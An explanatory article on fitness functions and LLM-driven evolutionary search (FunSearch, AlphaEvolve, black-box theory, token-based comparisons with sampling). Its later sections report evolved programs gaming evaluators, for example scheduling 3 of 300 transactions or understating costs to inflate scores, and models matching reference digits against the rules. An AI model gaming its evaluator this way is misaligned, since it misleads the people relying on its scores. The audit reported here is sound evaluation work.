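# Fitness functions and evolutionary search in the design of AI systems: whether a good enough score makes evolving unnecessary, and why scores fail on untested cases

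## How evolutionary search uses a fitness function

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by repeated trial and selection. A computer holds a collection of candidates, which may be programs, circuit layouts or sets of measurements for an aircraft. It scores each one, drops most of the low scorers, makes altered copies of the rest and repeats the process with the copies. The rule that assigns the score is the fitness function. The method and its vocabulary come from biology. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, traces them to the computer scientist John Holland, who argued in the early 1970s that the mechanisms of adaptive evolution were general enough to shape artificial systems too.

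Evolutionary search is appealing because checking an answer is often far easier than producing one. Anybody can check a school timetable for clashes, but drawing up a good timetable for a large school is hard. A designer who can judge a result but can't construct it can express that judgement as a score and use the search to construct the result.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a designer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers into ascending order. She writes five test cases, each a list on which she will run every candidate program: [1, 2, 3], [2, 1], [3, 1, 2], [3, 2, 1] and [4, 3, 2, 1]. A candidate's fitness is the number of lists it returns in the right order, from 0 to 5. The evaluator is whatever computes that number. Here a few lines of code are enough, but in other projects the evaluator is a model or a person.

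The search needs somewhere to start, and the starting candidate can be close to worthless. Say it hands back every list unchanged. It scores 1, because the first list is already in order. Next comes variation: the system makes altered copies of the candidate, traditionally by random edits or by splicing two candidates together. The evaluator runs the copies and scores them. Selection follows, in which the system keeps the better scorers as parents for the next round. Then the loop repeats, until the computing budget runs out or a candidate reaches the target score. A run might throw up candidates like these:

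| What the candidate does | Lists it gets right | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the list unchanged | 1 2 3 | 1 |
| Swaps the first two numbers if they are out of order | 1 2 3; 2 1 | 2 |
| Goes through the list once, swapping neighbours that are out of order | 1 2 3; 2 1; 3 1 2 | 3 |
| Reverses the list | 2 1; 3 2 1; 4 3 2 1 | 3 |
| Goes through the list twice, swapping as before | all except 4 3 2 1 | 4 |
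| Goes through the list three times, swapping as before | all five | 5 |

The program that goes through the list once, swapping items, and the program that reverses the list both score 3. A human reader can see that the swapping program is a step toward a real sorting method, while the reversing program happened to be tested on lists that suited it. Selection uses only the scores, so it treats the two programs as equal. If the system kept only one program and broke the tie in favor of the reversing program, the next round would start from that one. This is one reason most systems keep a varied population rather than only the current top scorer.

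Toffoli calls the generic program that runs the loop the "driver". It works without any information about what a candidate means, because only the fitness function encodes that meaning. This is a strength, since the same driver can evolve delivery routes or aircraft designs once somebody swaps the fitness function. It also means that whatever the designer cares about can affect selection only through the score.

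The evaluator, too, has limited information. It has five lists and their right answers, but no information about the lists the designer will want to sort later. The designer knows what sorted lists are for but may not know what a good sorting program looks like.

Independent sampling is a simpler procedure to compare with evolutionary search. A system draws many candidates from the task description alone, scores them with the same fitness function and keeps the best. No candidate builds on an earlier one, so the scores don't influence what the system tries next.

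### Language models as the source of variation

For decades designers wrote the rules of variation by hand, but a random change to the text of a program usually breaks it. More careful rules are hard to design and may miss what matters in a given field, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) argue in *AlphaEvolve*. Recent systems instead have a large language model read a program and propose a change to it.

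*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a loop could produce new mathematics. It describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system for problems that are "easy to evaluate" and "hard to solve". One of them is to find the largest possible cap set, a collection of points, each written as a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, in which no three points lie on a line (lines wrap around at the edges). Checking a proposed set is routine, but finding a large one is hard. For strings of length eight, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the size of the search space at around 3 to the power 1600.

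FunSearch evolved a short function that assigns each point a priority, rather than the sets themselves. A fixed program then built a set by adding points in order of priority wherever the rules allowed. The first version gave every point a priority of zero. For each new attempt, FunSearch placed two earlier versions in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and had the language model write the next in the series. The evaluator ran the result, checked that the set was valid and returned the set's size as the score. When a problem had several inputs, FunSearch combined their scores into one, for instance by averaging. FunSearch discarded programs that exceeded their time limit or produced invalid output.

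FunSearch divided its programs into separate populations, called islands, to maintain variety. Periodically, it emptied the worse half of the islands and refilled them with copies of the best programs from the other half. The published results took on the order of a million samples from the language model. One of those results was a program that builds a cap set of 512 points for strings of length eight, larger than any previously known.

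AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind, is the main system of this kind today, and Google offers it to cloud customers. It divides the work between user and system as FunSearch does. The user supplies a function named `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers, and a complete starting program with markers around the parts the system may change. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* asks for working starting code that still needs optimizing against the user's metrics.

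Novikov and colleagues describe one round of the loop in six lines of pseudo-code. A database supplies a parent program and a few others as inspiration. The system builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions and any background the user has added, such as a research article. The language model returns edits, each specifying a passage of code to find and its replacement. The system applies the edits to the parent to produce a child program. The evaluator runs the child, and the system adds the child and its scores to the database. Some later users describe a stricter final step. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on speeding up computation with encrypted data, only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

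AlphaEvolve works on much the same principle as FunSearch, but at a larger scale. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any language. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples from the language model instead of millions, so a user can spend something like 100 hours of computing on evaluating each candidate. The user can arrange the test cases in order of difficulty so that weak candidates fail early. Parts of AI systems can be candidates too. Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for dividing up the matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models, with running time on real chips as the score. The evolved rule made the matrix multiplication software 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

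A candidate can be a program that searches for the object the designer wants, rather than the object itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and evolved search programs of this kind for most of the constructions. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its fitness is the score of the best object it finds. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model thus starts a search through millions of possibilities that takes little compute.

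The language model keeps the search from being blind, because it proposes changes using the code, the earlier scores and extensive knowledge of published mathematics and programming. Advice in the prompt can also make a very large difference. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on Nikodym sets, which are arrangements of points that mathematicians want to make as small as possible. On a grid of q by q points, AlphaEvolve at first found only sets that left out a number of points growing like q log q. They then repeated the experiment with a prompt mentioning that it was possible to leave out many more, about q to the power 3/2. AlphaEvolve soon found sets that left out a number of that order, and it eventually matched the known figure. The fitness function had not changed, so the added knowledge entered through the step that proposes candidates, while the system still used the scores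 to decide which ones to keep.

### Fitness, reward, loss and the goal behind them

Three kinds of number are easy to confuse here, because each of them tells a computer that one result is better than another.

A fitness function assigns a number to each candidate as a whole, and the search uses these numbers to select which candidates to keep and vary. The function can be any rule that an evaluator can apply, including one whose value jumps abruptly.

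A reward function scores an agent's actions or results during reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It plays the same role as fitness in evolution, but the training procedure uses it to adjust a model's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

A training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce it. Training usually computes each step from the slope of the loss, so designers choose losses that change gradually as the weights change.

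AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights unchanged. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses an open-source imitation of the system, contrasts this with methods that train a model on the problem it is meant to solve. A candidate program can still contain a loss, as in AlphaEvolve's best-known result, where the aim was to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of single numbers. Novikov and colleagues began with a program that tries to break a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, because the number of pieces equals the number of multiplications. During each run of the program, a loss measured how far the pieces were from adding up to the table. The fitness depended on the smallest number of pieces the program achieved and how often it achieved this from different random starts. The search could also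 rewrite the loss, and it added noise and a penalty that pushed the entries towards whole and half numbers. One evolved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

A fitness function is meant to serve an intended goal, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for that goal. The designer of the sorting program wants it to sort every list she will ever give it, and her proxy is its success on five short lists.

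The gap between the score and the goal varies from problem to problem. With cap sets it is very small, because the mathematicians wanted a large valid set and the evaluator checked that each set was valid and counted its elements. Google's data centres are a harder case. The goal there was to stop wasting machines that have run out of memory while their processors sit idle, or the reverse. Novikov and colleagues could not try every candidate rule on live machines, so they scored candidates in a simulator using records of past workloads. Before deploying the winning rule, they ran a held-out test on recent workloads that the search had never used. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This shows that a proxy can be good, but Novikov and colleagues needed checks outside the search to find that out.

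Some goals cannot be measured directly. Novikov and colleagues give the simplicity of a program as an example and have a separate language model grade it, which adds another proxy to the evaluator. Even in mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues saw runs that scored well by exploiting loopholes in the evaluator.

### Two questions about a good score

People who praise or criticize a fitness function often treat two questions as one: whether a good enough score makes the search unnecessary, and whether a high score shows that the result is what we wanted.

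Whether a good fitness function makes search redundant is a question about the work needed to reach a result. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) raises a version of it about AlphaEvolve, asking why one shouldn't just describe the problem to a language model and request the perfect algorithm. Toffoli holds that writing the fitness function should take much less knowledge and effort than designing the object directly. If scoring cameras required most of the knowledge needed to build one, the designer might wonder why she was running a search.

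Whether a high score can be trusted is a separate question from whether search is needed. The cap set evaluator leaves almost no doubt about how good a given set is, yet mathematicians had that check for years without finding the set of 512 points. Any programmer can write a sorting routine without a search, though a high score doesn't guarantee that a program sorts correctly. The program that goes through the list three times earned its score of 5 in the table without using a loophole, but it returns 2 1 3 4 5 when given 5 4 3 2 1.

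## What a fitness function must contain before search becomes unnecessary

A fitness function can always give the best candidate the highest score and still not help a search find it. Nearly all the candidates a search tries are wrong, so its speed depends on how the function scores those, and two functions that rank the same candidate highest can score the rest very differently.

### Three scores with the same best answer

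Suppose a designer wants one particular string of 20 zeros and ones, out of the 1,048,576 that exist. A search method can submit any string and receive its score, but it gets no other information. Computer scientists call this the black-box setting. They measure a method's efficiency by the average number of strings it submits until it finds the right one.

The first score is 1 for the right string and 0 for all the others. Theorists call this a needle in a haystack. A failed attempt rules out only the string that was tried, so no black-box method can do better than trying strings at random without repeats. That takes (2^20 + 1)/2, or 524,288.5, evaluations on average. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, credits the proof to Droste, Jansen and Wegener.

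The second score counts the correct bits, from 0 to 20. The right string again scores highest, but a nearly right string now scores higher than a poor one, and even the simplest evolutionary algorithm can use that difference. The algorithm keeps a single parent, starting with a random string. In each round it copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/20, and replaces the parent if the copy scores at least as high. If the parent has w wrong bits, the chance that the copy corrects exactly one and changes nothing else is w × (1/20) × (19/20)^19, slightly more than w/(20e), where e is about 2.718. This happens about once in five rounds with ten wrong bits, and about once in 53 with one wrong bit left. Adding up the waiting times gives a total that grows like e·n·ln n for strings of n bits, which is about 163 when n is 20.

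That figure is a little too high, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and a copy sometimes corrects two at once. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a sharper formula, which *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives as roughly e·n·ln n − 1.89n + 1.36 ln n + 0.60. For 20 bits, the formula gives about 130 evaluations, and finding the needle takes about 4,000 times as many. For 40 bits, it gives about 330, and finding the needle takes about 550 billion.

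The third score gives 1 point for a correct first bit, 2 for a correct second bit and 4 for a correct third, doubling with each further bit. The score written in binary therefore shows which bits are correct. A method can submit one random string, correct all the wrong bits and submit the answer on its second try. Doerr gives the average number of evaluations as just under two.

| Score | Cost for the best possible method | Cost for the one-parent evolutionary algorithm |
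|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 524,288.5 | at least 524,288.5 |
| Number of correct bits | at least 4; grows like n/log n | about 130 |
| Correct bits weighted 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | just under 2 | grows no faster than n log n |

The doubling score makes search unnecessary only for a method that reads its digits. The one-parent algorithm just compares two scores to decide which string to keep. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) shows that this algorithm needs on the order of n ln n evaluations with the doubling score, as it does with bit counting. Bit counts also contain more information than the algorithm uses. In the 1960s Erdős and Rényi showed that one can very probably work out the target from the scores of a set of random strings, fixed in advance and on the order of n/log n in number. That procedure doesn't build on earlier attempts, but its user has to know how the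 score works.

Counting evaluations can also understate how much computation a search takes. Doerr gives the example of finding the largest group of people in a network who are all connected to each other. A black-box method can check each pair in turn, which takes 4,950 evaluations for a network of 100 people, and submit the largest group on evaluation 4,951. Before that last evaluation, though, it has to search for the largest group without using the evaluator, and this may take exponential time.

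Whoever writes a toy score that counts correct bits must already know the right string, but in practice informative scores often come from measurement. A wind tunnel can measure the drag on a mediocre wing even though nobody knows the best one. Designers can also add information by hand. Suppose a factory scores its schedules by when a rush order finishes. A change that brings forward one intermediate step may not change the finishing time, so selection doesn't favour it. If the designer adds a penalty for delays to single steps, the change scores higher and survives. Adding information this way is risky, though. A chess program that earns points for capturing pieces gets feedback long before the game ends, but it may capture pieces and still lose.

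### A score that contains the finished search

A value function rates a situation by what it can lead to, whereas the scores discussed so far rate a candidate as it stands. In a game, or any other task made up of successive decisions, the optimal value function assigns each situation the best result an agent can still achieve from there. An agent with this function and a model, meaning a way to work out where each action leads, needs to look only one step ahead. For each available action, it adds any immediate reward to the value of the situation that follows, then takes the action with the highest total. An action-value function scores each action directly, so the agent doesn't need the model. *3.8 Optimal Value Functions*, a set of study notes on reinforcement learning, describes the action-value function as a cache of the results of all one-step searches.

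Chess has such a function for positions with few pieces left. An endgame tablebase stores the outcome, under perfect play, of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. Its makers start from the checkmates and work backward. They mark the positions in which a player can give mate at once, then those in which the opponent cannot avoid reaching one of these, and so on until they can add no more, at which point the remaining positions are draws.

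The score has to measure progress toward a win as well as whether the position is won. The Syzygy tables for chess endgames record whether a position is won, drawn or lost. A player who looked up only this would never throw away a win, but might never finish the game. Many moves keep a won position won, and the player could shuffle among them until the game was drawn under the fifty-move rule, which applies after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The makers therefore added a second set of tables, which record the distance to the next capture or pawn move that keeps the result. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement on the chess site Lichess, revoof calls these tables necessary for finishing complicated endings reliably. According to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual for the python-chess programming library, choosing moves by distance guarantees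 the win because it makes progress while keeping the position won.

A player with these tables does not search, because the search was done when the tables were built. Building the seven-piece tables took exactly five months on two machines, one of them with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. They cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions and fill 18.4 terabytes. Nobody has finished the eight-piece tables, which would cover about 90 times as many positions, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

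When the values are only approximate, looking further ahead helps. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that the loss from looking k steps ahead with imperfect values is at most 2εγ^k/(1 − γ). ε measures how inconsistent the values are from one step to the next, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the task discounts a result for each step of delay. With exact values, ε is 0 and one step of lookahead is enough. With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the limit is 1.8 for one step and about 0.7 for ten. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, gets rough values from a neural network, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that deep lookahead makes up for their errors.

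In the sorting example, a value function for evolving programs would rank the swapping program above the other program that scored 3. Because enough edits can turn any program into any other, the function would have to count the edits still needed, much as the chess tables count moves. With this score, the designer could keep one program and always make the best edit. But to write the function, she would have to work out where every half-finished program leads, which is the search she wanted to avoid.

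### Scores with a slope

Most useful scores lie somewhere between the needle and the tablebase. An important group changes smoothly with a set of numbers, as a training loss does with a model's weights. The slope of such a score gives the direction to move every number at once, and how much a small move in each would change the score. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves the score. An evolutionary algorithm would have to find that direction by making altered copies and comparing them, which is very wasteful with billions of weights.

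Sometimes the slope of a fitness function is enough to find the best candidate without a search. Suppose there are 20 target numbers, and a candidate's fitness is minus the sum of its squared distances from them. The slope for each number is twice its distance from the target, so a single step of half the slope makes all 20 correct. Fitting a straight line to data by least squares is just as easy, because a textbook formula gives the best line directly. These cases are exceptions to the lesson of the tablebase, because writing the score didn't require a long search either.

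Most smooth scores have a more complicated shape. Gradient descent then takes many steps and may stop at a point that is better than everything nearby but worse than one further away. It therefore replaces evolution with another kind of search. It also needs a score that changes gradually as the candidate changes. Most small changes to a program leave the number of tests it passes the same, while others make it jump, and there is nothing halfway between two versions of a line of code. The two methods can be combined. In AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication record, each run of the evolved program used gradient descent. Georgiev and colleagues found with AlphaEvolve that finely graded scores can help evolution too.

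### Sampling and keeping the best

If the source of candidates is good enough, a score that only separates right from wrong will do. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability q. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance and three hundred give 95%. If q is one in a million, it takes about three million attempts to reach 95%.

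The value of q depends on the knowledge used to propose candidates, not on the score. In the needle problem, somebody who could narrow the right string down to 100 possibilities would need 50.5 evaluations on average instead of 524,288.5, with the same score. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a language model misreads a task in the same way every time, its q for that task is zero and more samples won't help.

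Evolution has the advantage over repeated fresh attempts when a task divides into parts and the score gives credit for each. Suppose ten things have to go right, each with a probability of one in ten. A fresh attempt gets all ten right about once in ten billion tries. If the score credits each part, and the search can keep finished parts while it works on the next, each part takes ten tries on average and the whole task takes about a hundred. With a right-or-wrong score this advantage disappears, because a solution with nine parts right scores the same as one with none. Real tasks divide less neatly, so the size of evolution's advantage has to be measured.

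### Checking and finding in current mathematics

HorizonMath is a set of 113 problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) collected them from the research literature for *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Ten have known solutions and are used for calibration, while the other 103 are unsolved. In many, the task is to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only approximate, and the checker compares the formula's value with a reference to up to 20 digits. In others, the task is to produce a construction that beats a published record, or an object that nobody has found.

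One of the missing objects is a set of three Latin squares. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten digits appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every ordered pair of digits exactly once. Nobody knows whether three squares of order 10 can all be orthogonal to each other. A program can instantly check a proposed trio by going through its rows, columns and 300 overlaid pairs. But there are 10^300 ways to fill three such grids with digits, and the checker returns only pass or fail.

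Wang and colleagues tried nine leading models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved seven of the ten calibration problems and six of the 103 unsolved ones, for a total of 13, though a later passage on costs puts the total at 15. Its six included the three that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight models solved none of the unsolved problems. The same checkers scored both GPT models, so the gain came from better proposals, not better scoring.

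The models attempted nearly every problem only once, so the results show that q is low for most of these problems, but not what thousands of attempts, or an evolutionary search against the same checkers, would find. The tested models are also no longer the strongest. Wang and colleagues list newer work, including ten results by OpenAI's Astra model on longstanding problems.

Even here, a short program was not enough to check the answers. A model can match the digits of a number by calculating it numerically, without finding the formula the problem asks for. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, produced 50 solutions that matched the reference but broke the rules. Wang and colleagues screened out such answers with a language model, which they admit can make mistakes. Passing both checks makes a formula a strong conjecture but does not prove it.

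### Scores that lead away from the answer

A score can be worse than uninformative. In the 20-bit example, suppose each string gets a point for every wrong bit, except the right string, which gets 21 points and so is still the best answer. The one-parent algorithm climbs steadily to the string with every bit wrong. From there, it can improve only by flipping all 20 bits at once, which happens about once in 10^26 rounds. Trying every string would take about a million evaluations. Hwang and colleagues mention functions this hard, which Droste and colleagues constructed to show how badly the algorithm can do.

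Researchers call such scores deceptive. Doerr describes milder ones, which count the correct bits as before but drop to zero close to the right string. If every string with one to three wrong bits scores zero, the algorithm reaches a string with four wrong bits and then has to correct all four in one step. The running time grows like n to the power 4, where n is the length of the string.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's remedy is to ignore the goal during the search. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from that of earlier candidates. They tested it on simulated robots in mazes. A fitness function that rewards closeness to the exit draws the robots into a dead end beside it, and selection keeps them there because leaving requires first moving away from the exit. Under novelty search, a robot scores well for finishing where few others have finished.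 Once many robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there scores poorly, and the population spreads through the rest of the maze. In the harder of their mazes, novelty search found the way through in almost every run, while rewarding closeness seldom worked.

This is good evidence that a sensible-looking score can do harm, but it doesn't show that search can work without knowledge of the problem. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finishes, and a maze has a limited number of places. If every string counts as a new behaviour, novelty search on the needle problem amounts to trying the strings one after another.

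### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

Critics of general search methods often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, if every possible way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well on average. Keeping the best candidates then works no better than guessing or keeping the worst.

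For example, with three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible fitness functions. If the first candidate scores 1, four functions remain possible. The second candidate scores 1 in two of those four, as does the third, so the first score doesn't help predict the others.

Evolution may still do better than guessing on the problems people actually have. Almost all the functions in the theorem's average are random lists of scores, in which similar candidates have unrelated scores. Writing down a typical one for 20-bit strings and scores of 0 or 1 takes about a million bits, whereas the fitness functions people use fit into a short program.

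However, a short description alone doesn't let a search beat guessing. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) observes that needle functions are short too, since one only has to state where the needle is, and that the theorem still holds for them. The relevant test is to shuffle the scores among the candidates. Shuffling a needle function produces another needle function, so no method has anything to exploit. The one-parent algorithm depends on each corrected bit raising the score by one, and shuffling the bit counts destroys that pattern. A search can beat guessing only when the scores have such a pattern and the method makes changes that fit it.

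### An exact score that evolution cannot use

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist, built a mathematical model of which functions evolution can reach in a reasonable time. A candidate in his model is a rule that answers yes or no for each input. Its fitness is how often it agrees with an ideal rule, which the process estimates from a limited sample of inputs. In each generation, the process tests small mutations of the current rule and chooses at random among those that improve the estimate by more than a set tolerance. If there are none, it chooses a neutral mutation at random. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal rule with high probability, and the number of generations, mutations and samples it needs grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size.

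When all combinations of inputs are equally likely, evolution can find short rules such as "inputs 2, 5 and 9 are all true", but it cannot find parity functions. A parity function looks at a certain subset of the inputs and answers yes if an odd number of them are true. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all possible combinations of inputs, so a parity function that looks at only nine of the ten right inputs scores 50%, the same as random guessing. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 parity functions, one for each subset. The right one scores 100% and all the others score 50%. The fitness function is well defined, but as in the needle-in-a-haystack problem, the scores don't show which wrong candidates are closer to the right one.

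The test cases contain enough information to find the answer. Each input, together with its correct answer, gives an equation about which inputs belong to the subset. With a few more than 20 random cases, the elimination method taught in school can usually solve these equations, using odd and even instead of ordinary numbers. The evaluator loses this information when it reduces the cases to a percentage. A designer who uses a language model to propose changes can keep some of it by putting the failed cases in the prompt along with the score.

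### When the claim is true

A fitness function makes search unnecessary exactly when someone who has it can work out the best candidate with little computation, without trying many alternatives. A function can score every finished candidate perfectly and still not make this possible, as the needle example shows.

Search is unnecessary when the fitness function has a known form that one can solve for its maximum, as with the doubling score and the least-squares line. It is also unnecessary when the function ranks every possible next step by the best result that step can lead to and by the distance still to go, provided that the designer can list the steps and predict where each one leads. Problems of the first kind are easy once somebody has written them down properly. Ranking every next step usually takes a lot of computation, because somebody has to do the search to produce the ranking.

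A designer who can judge results but can't construct them is rarely in either position. Even if her score is entirely trustworthy, she still needs a source of good guesses or a score that rises as candidates get closer to what she wants.

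## How much evolution adds when the score is fixed

To measure what evolution adds, researchers keep the evaluator and the language model the same and change only how the search treats earlier candidates. They usually compare an evolutionary method with independent sampling. Both use the score to pick the best candidate, so any difference in their results comes from building on earlier candidates.

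Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, made this comparison on five tasks. In three, the program manages part of a computer system by scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), planning how to broadcast data cheaply (Cloudcast), or ordering transactions so that a batch finishes quickly. The other two are geometry problems. One is to pack circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. The other, the Heilbronn triangle problem, is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

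The study tested three evolutionary methods. OpenEvolve is an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, with separate populations and an archive of good programs. EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting programs, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it runs. Each method had 40 runs of 200 rounds on every task, for a total of 600 runs across all methods and tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the programs. For comparison, the same model wrote 8,000 independent samples for each task, as many as each method produced in its 40 runs.

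### Counting tokens instead of programs

Papers in this field usually measure a search by the number of proposals, or candidate programs, it produces. *EvoX* (2026), for example, sets its budget as a number of evaluation steps. Oved and colleagues object that proposals differ too much in the resources they use, so they instead count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

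An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens, depending on the task, and an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000, or 5.7 times as many on average. Most of the extra tokens are in the prompt, because an evolutionary prompt adds the program to edit and part of the archive to the task description, and both additions grow during the run. An evolutionary proposal also took 1.3 to 1.8 model calls on average, because some edits need retries and some methods make extra calls to steer the search.

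Suppose sampling and evolutionary search each get 40 million tokens. Sampling can produce 8,000 programs at 5,000 tokens each, while evolutionary search can produce about 1,430 at 28,000 tokens each. A comparison with equal numbers of programs would stop sampling after 1,430 attempts, with more than four-fifths of its tokens unused. Evolutionary methods also differ in token use. An AdaEvolve proposal uses about one and a half times as many tokens as an OpenEvolve proposal on average, and nearly twice as many on the Heilbronn problem.

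Oved and colleagues used their logs to find the best score each run had reached after any given number of tokens. They then calculated the expected best score for evolution and for sampling at the same number of tokens. The table shows evolution's score divided by sampling's, so 1.05 means that evolution's score was 5% higher. Each range covers the three methods, and the figures exclude cheating programs that a later audit caught.

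| Task | Cost of one proposal, in samples | Ratio with equal numbers of programs | Ratio with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 6.0 | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 pairs of task and method, and by 23 to 28% on three others, all on the Heilbronn problem. On the remaining pair, OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, sampling came out about 1% ahead, but the uncertainty is wide enough that either could be better.

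On most of the tasks Oved and colleagues tested, gpt-5-mini's best fresh programs scored close to its best evolved ones. Their figures support this milder claim better than their conclusion that the margin used to justify evolutionary systems is often an accounting artifact. Counting the budget in tokens instead of programs lowers evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%, and 11 of the 15 leads were already 5% or less when they counted programs. The switch gave sampling about six times as many attempts, but the extra attempts helped little. The last doubling of the number of samples raised the best score by less than 0.5% on three tasks, by 1.4% on Heilbronn and by 3.6% on Cloudcast.

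The value of a 4% lead also depends on the task. AlphaEvolve set its record for packing 26 circles by raising the sum of the radii from 2.634 to 2.6358, an increase of less than 0.1%. By that standard, the 4% that EvoX and AdaEvolve gained over sampling on circle packing is large.

### The program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions

Before the audit, the largest lead in the comparison was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as much as sampling's. The evaluator gives each candidate three workloads of 100 transactions and measures the makespan, the time until the last scheduled transaction finishes. The score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan). The evaluator checks that each schedule is a valid ordering of the transactions it contains, but not that it contains all 100.

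AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, which gave it a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. The cheating was less obvious in OpenEvolve's best program, which completed two workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third.

The same team had described these programs a month earlier. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) left them in the rankings so that their scores would remain comparable with published ones. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with the one-transaction schedule, so a researcher who ran it one or three times would probably have missed that schedule.

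AdaEvolve's lead stayed at 5.06 after tokens were counted, because the search had found the exploit early, using few tokens. For the audit, Oved and colleagues reran programs from both sides and counted the transactions each one scheduled. They credited each evolutionary run only with its best program that scheduled all 300, and dropped three runs in which all the top programs in the archive used the exploit. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02, and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's stayed at 1.04, since all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

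Such programs are a particular problem for evolution because it builds new candidates from high scorers. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. Independent sampling could also find the exploit by chance, but later samples would not inherit it.

The audit made a smaller difference on Cloudcast, where the evaluator priced a plan using data that the candidate had supplied. Removing an EvoX program that understated its costs cut EvoX's lead from 8% to 5%. In 22 of 120 PRISM runs, the top program failed to serve most requests, but the researchers' existing check on the success rate excluded those programs. The evaluators for both geometry problems check the finished arrangement directly, so the audit found no exploits there and the Heilbronn lead looks real.

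### How far the result carries

Oved and colleagues describe evolution's measured leads over sampling as lower bounds. They could compare the two only up to 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, because they had no more samples. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving, while evolution had used about a fifth of its logged data and was still improving. A larger budget would probably have widened the gap.

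Oved and colleagues also favoured evolution, though, by dividing each token budget among the number of runs that gave the evolutionary method its best expected score. Somebody starting a new project wouldn't know that number, and it varies a great deal. In their earlier paper, with a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of methods can also change with the number of runs. On Heilbronn, AdaEvolve has the highest expected score from a single run, but EvoX has the highest from the best of 40.

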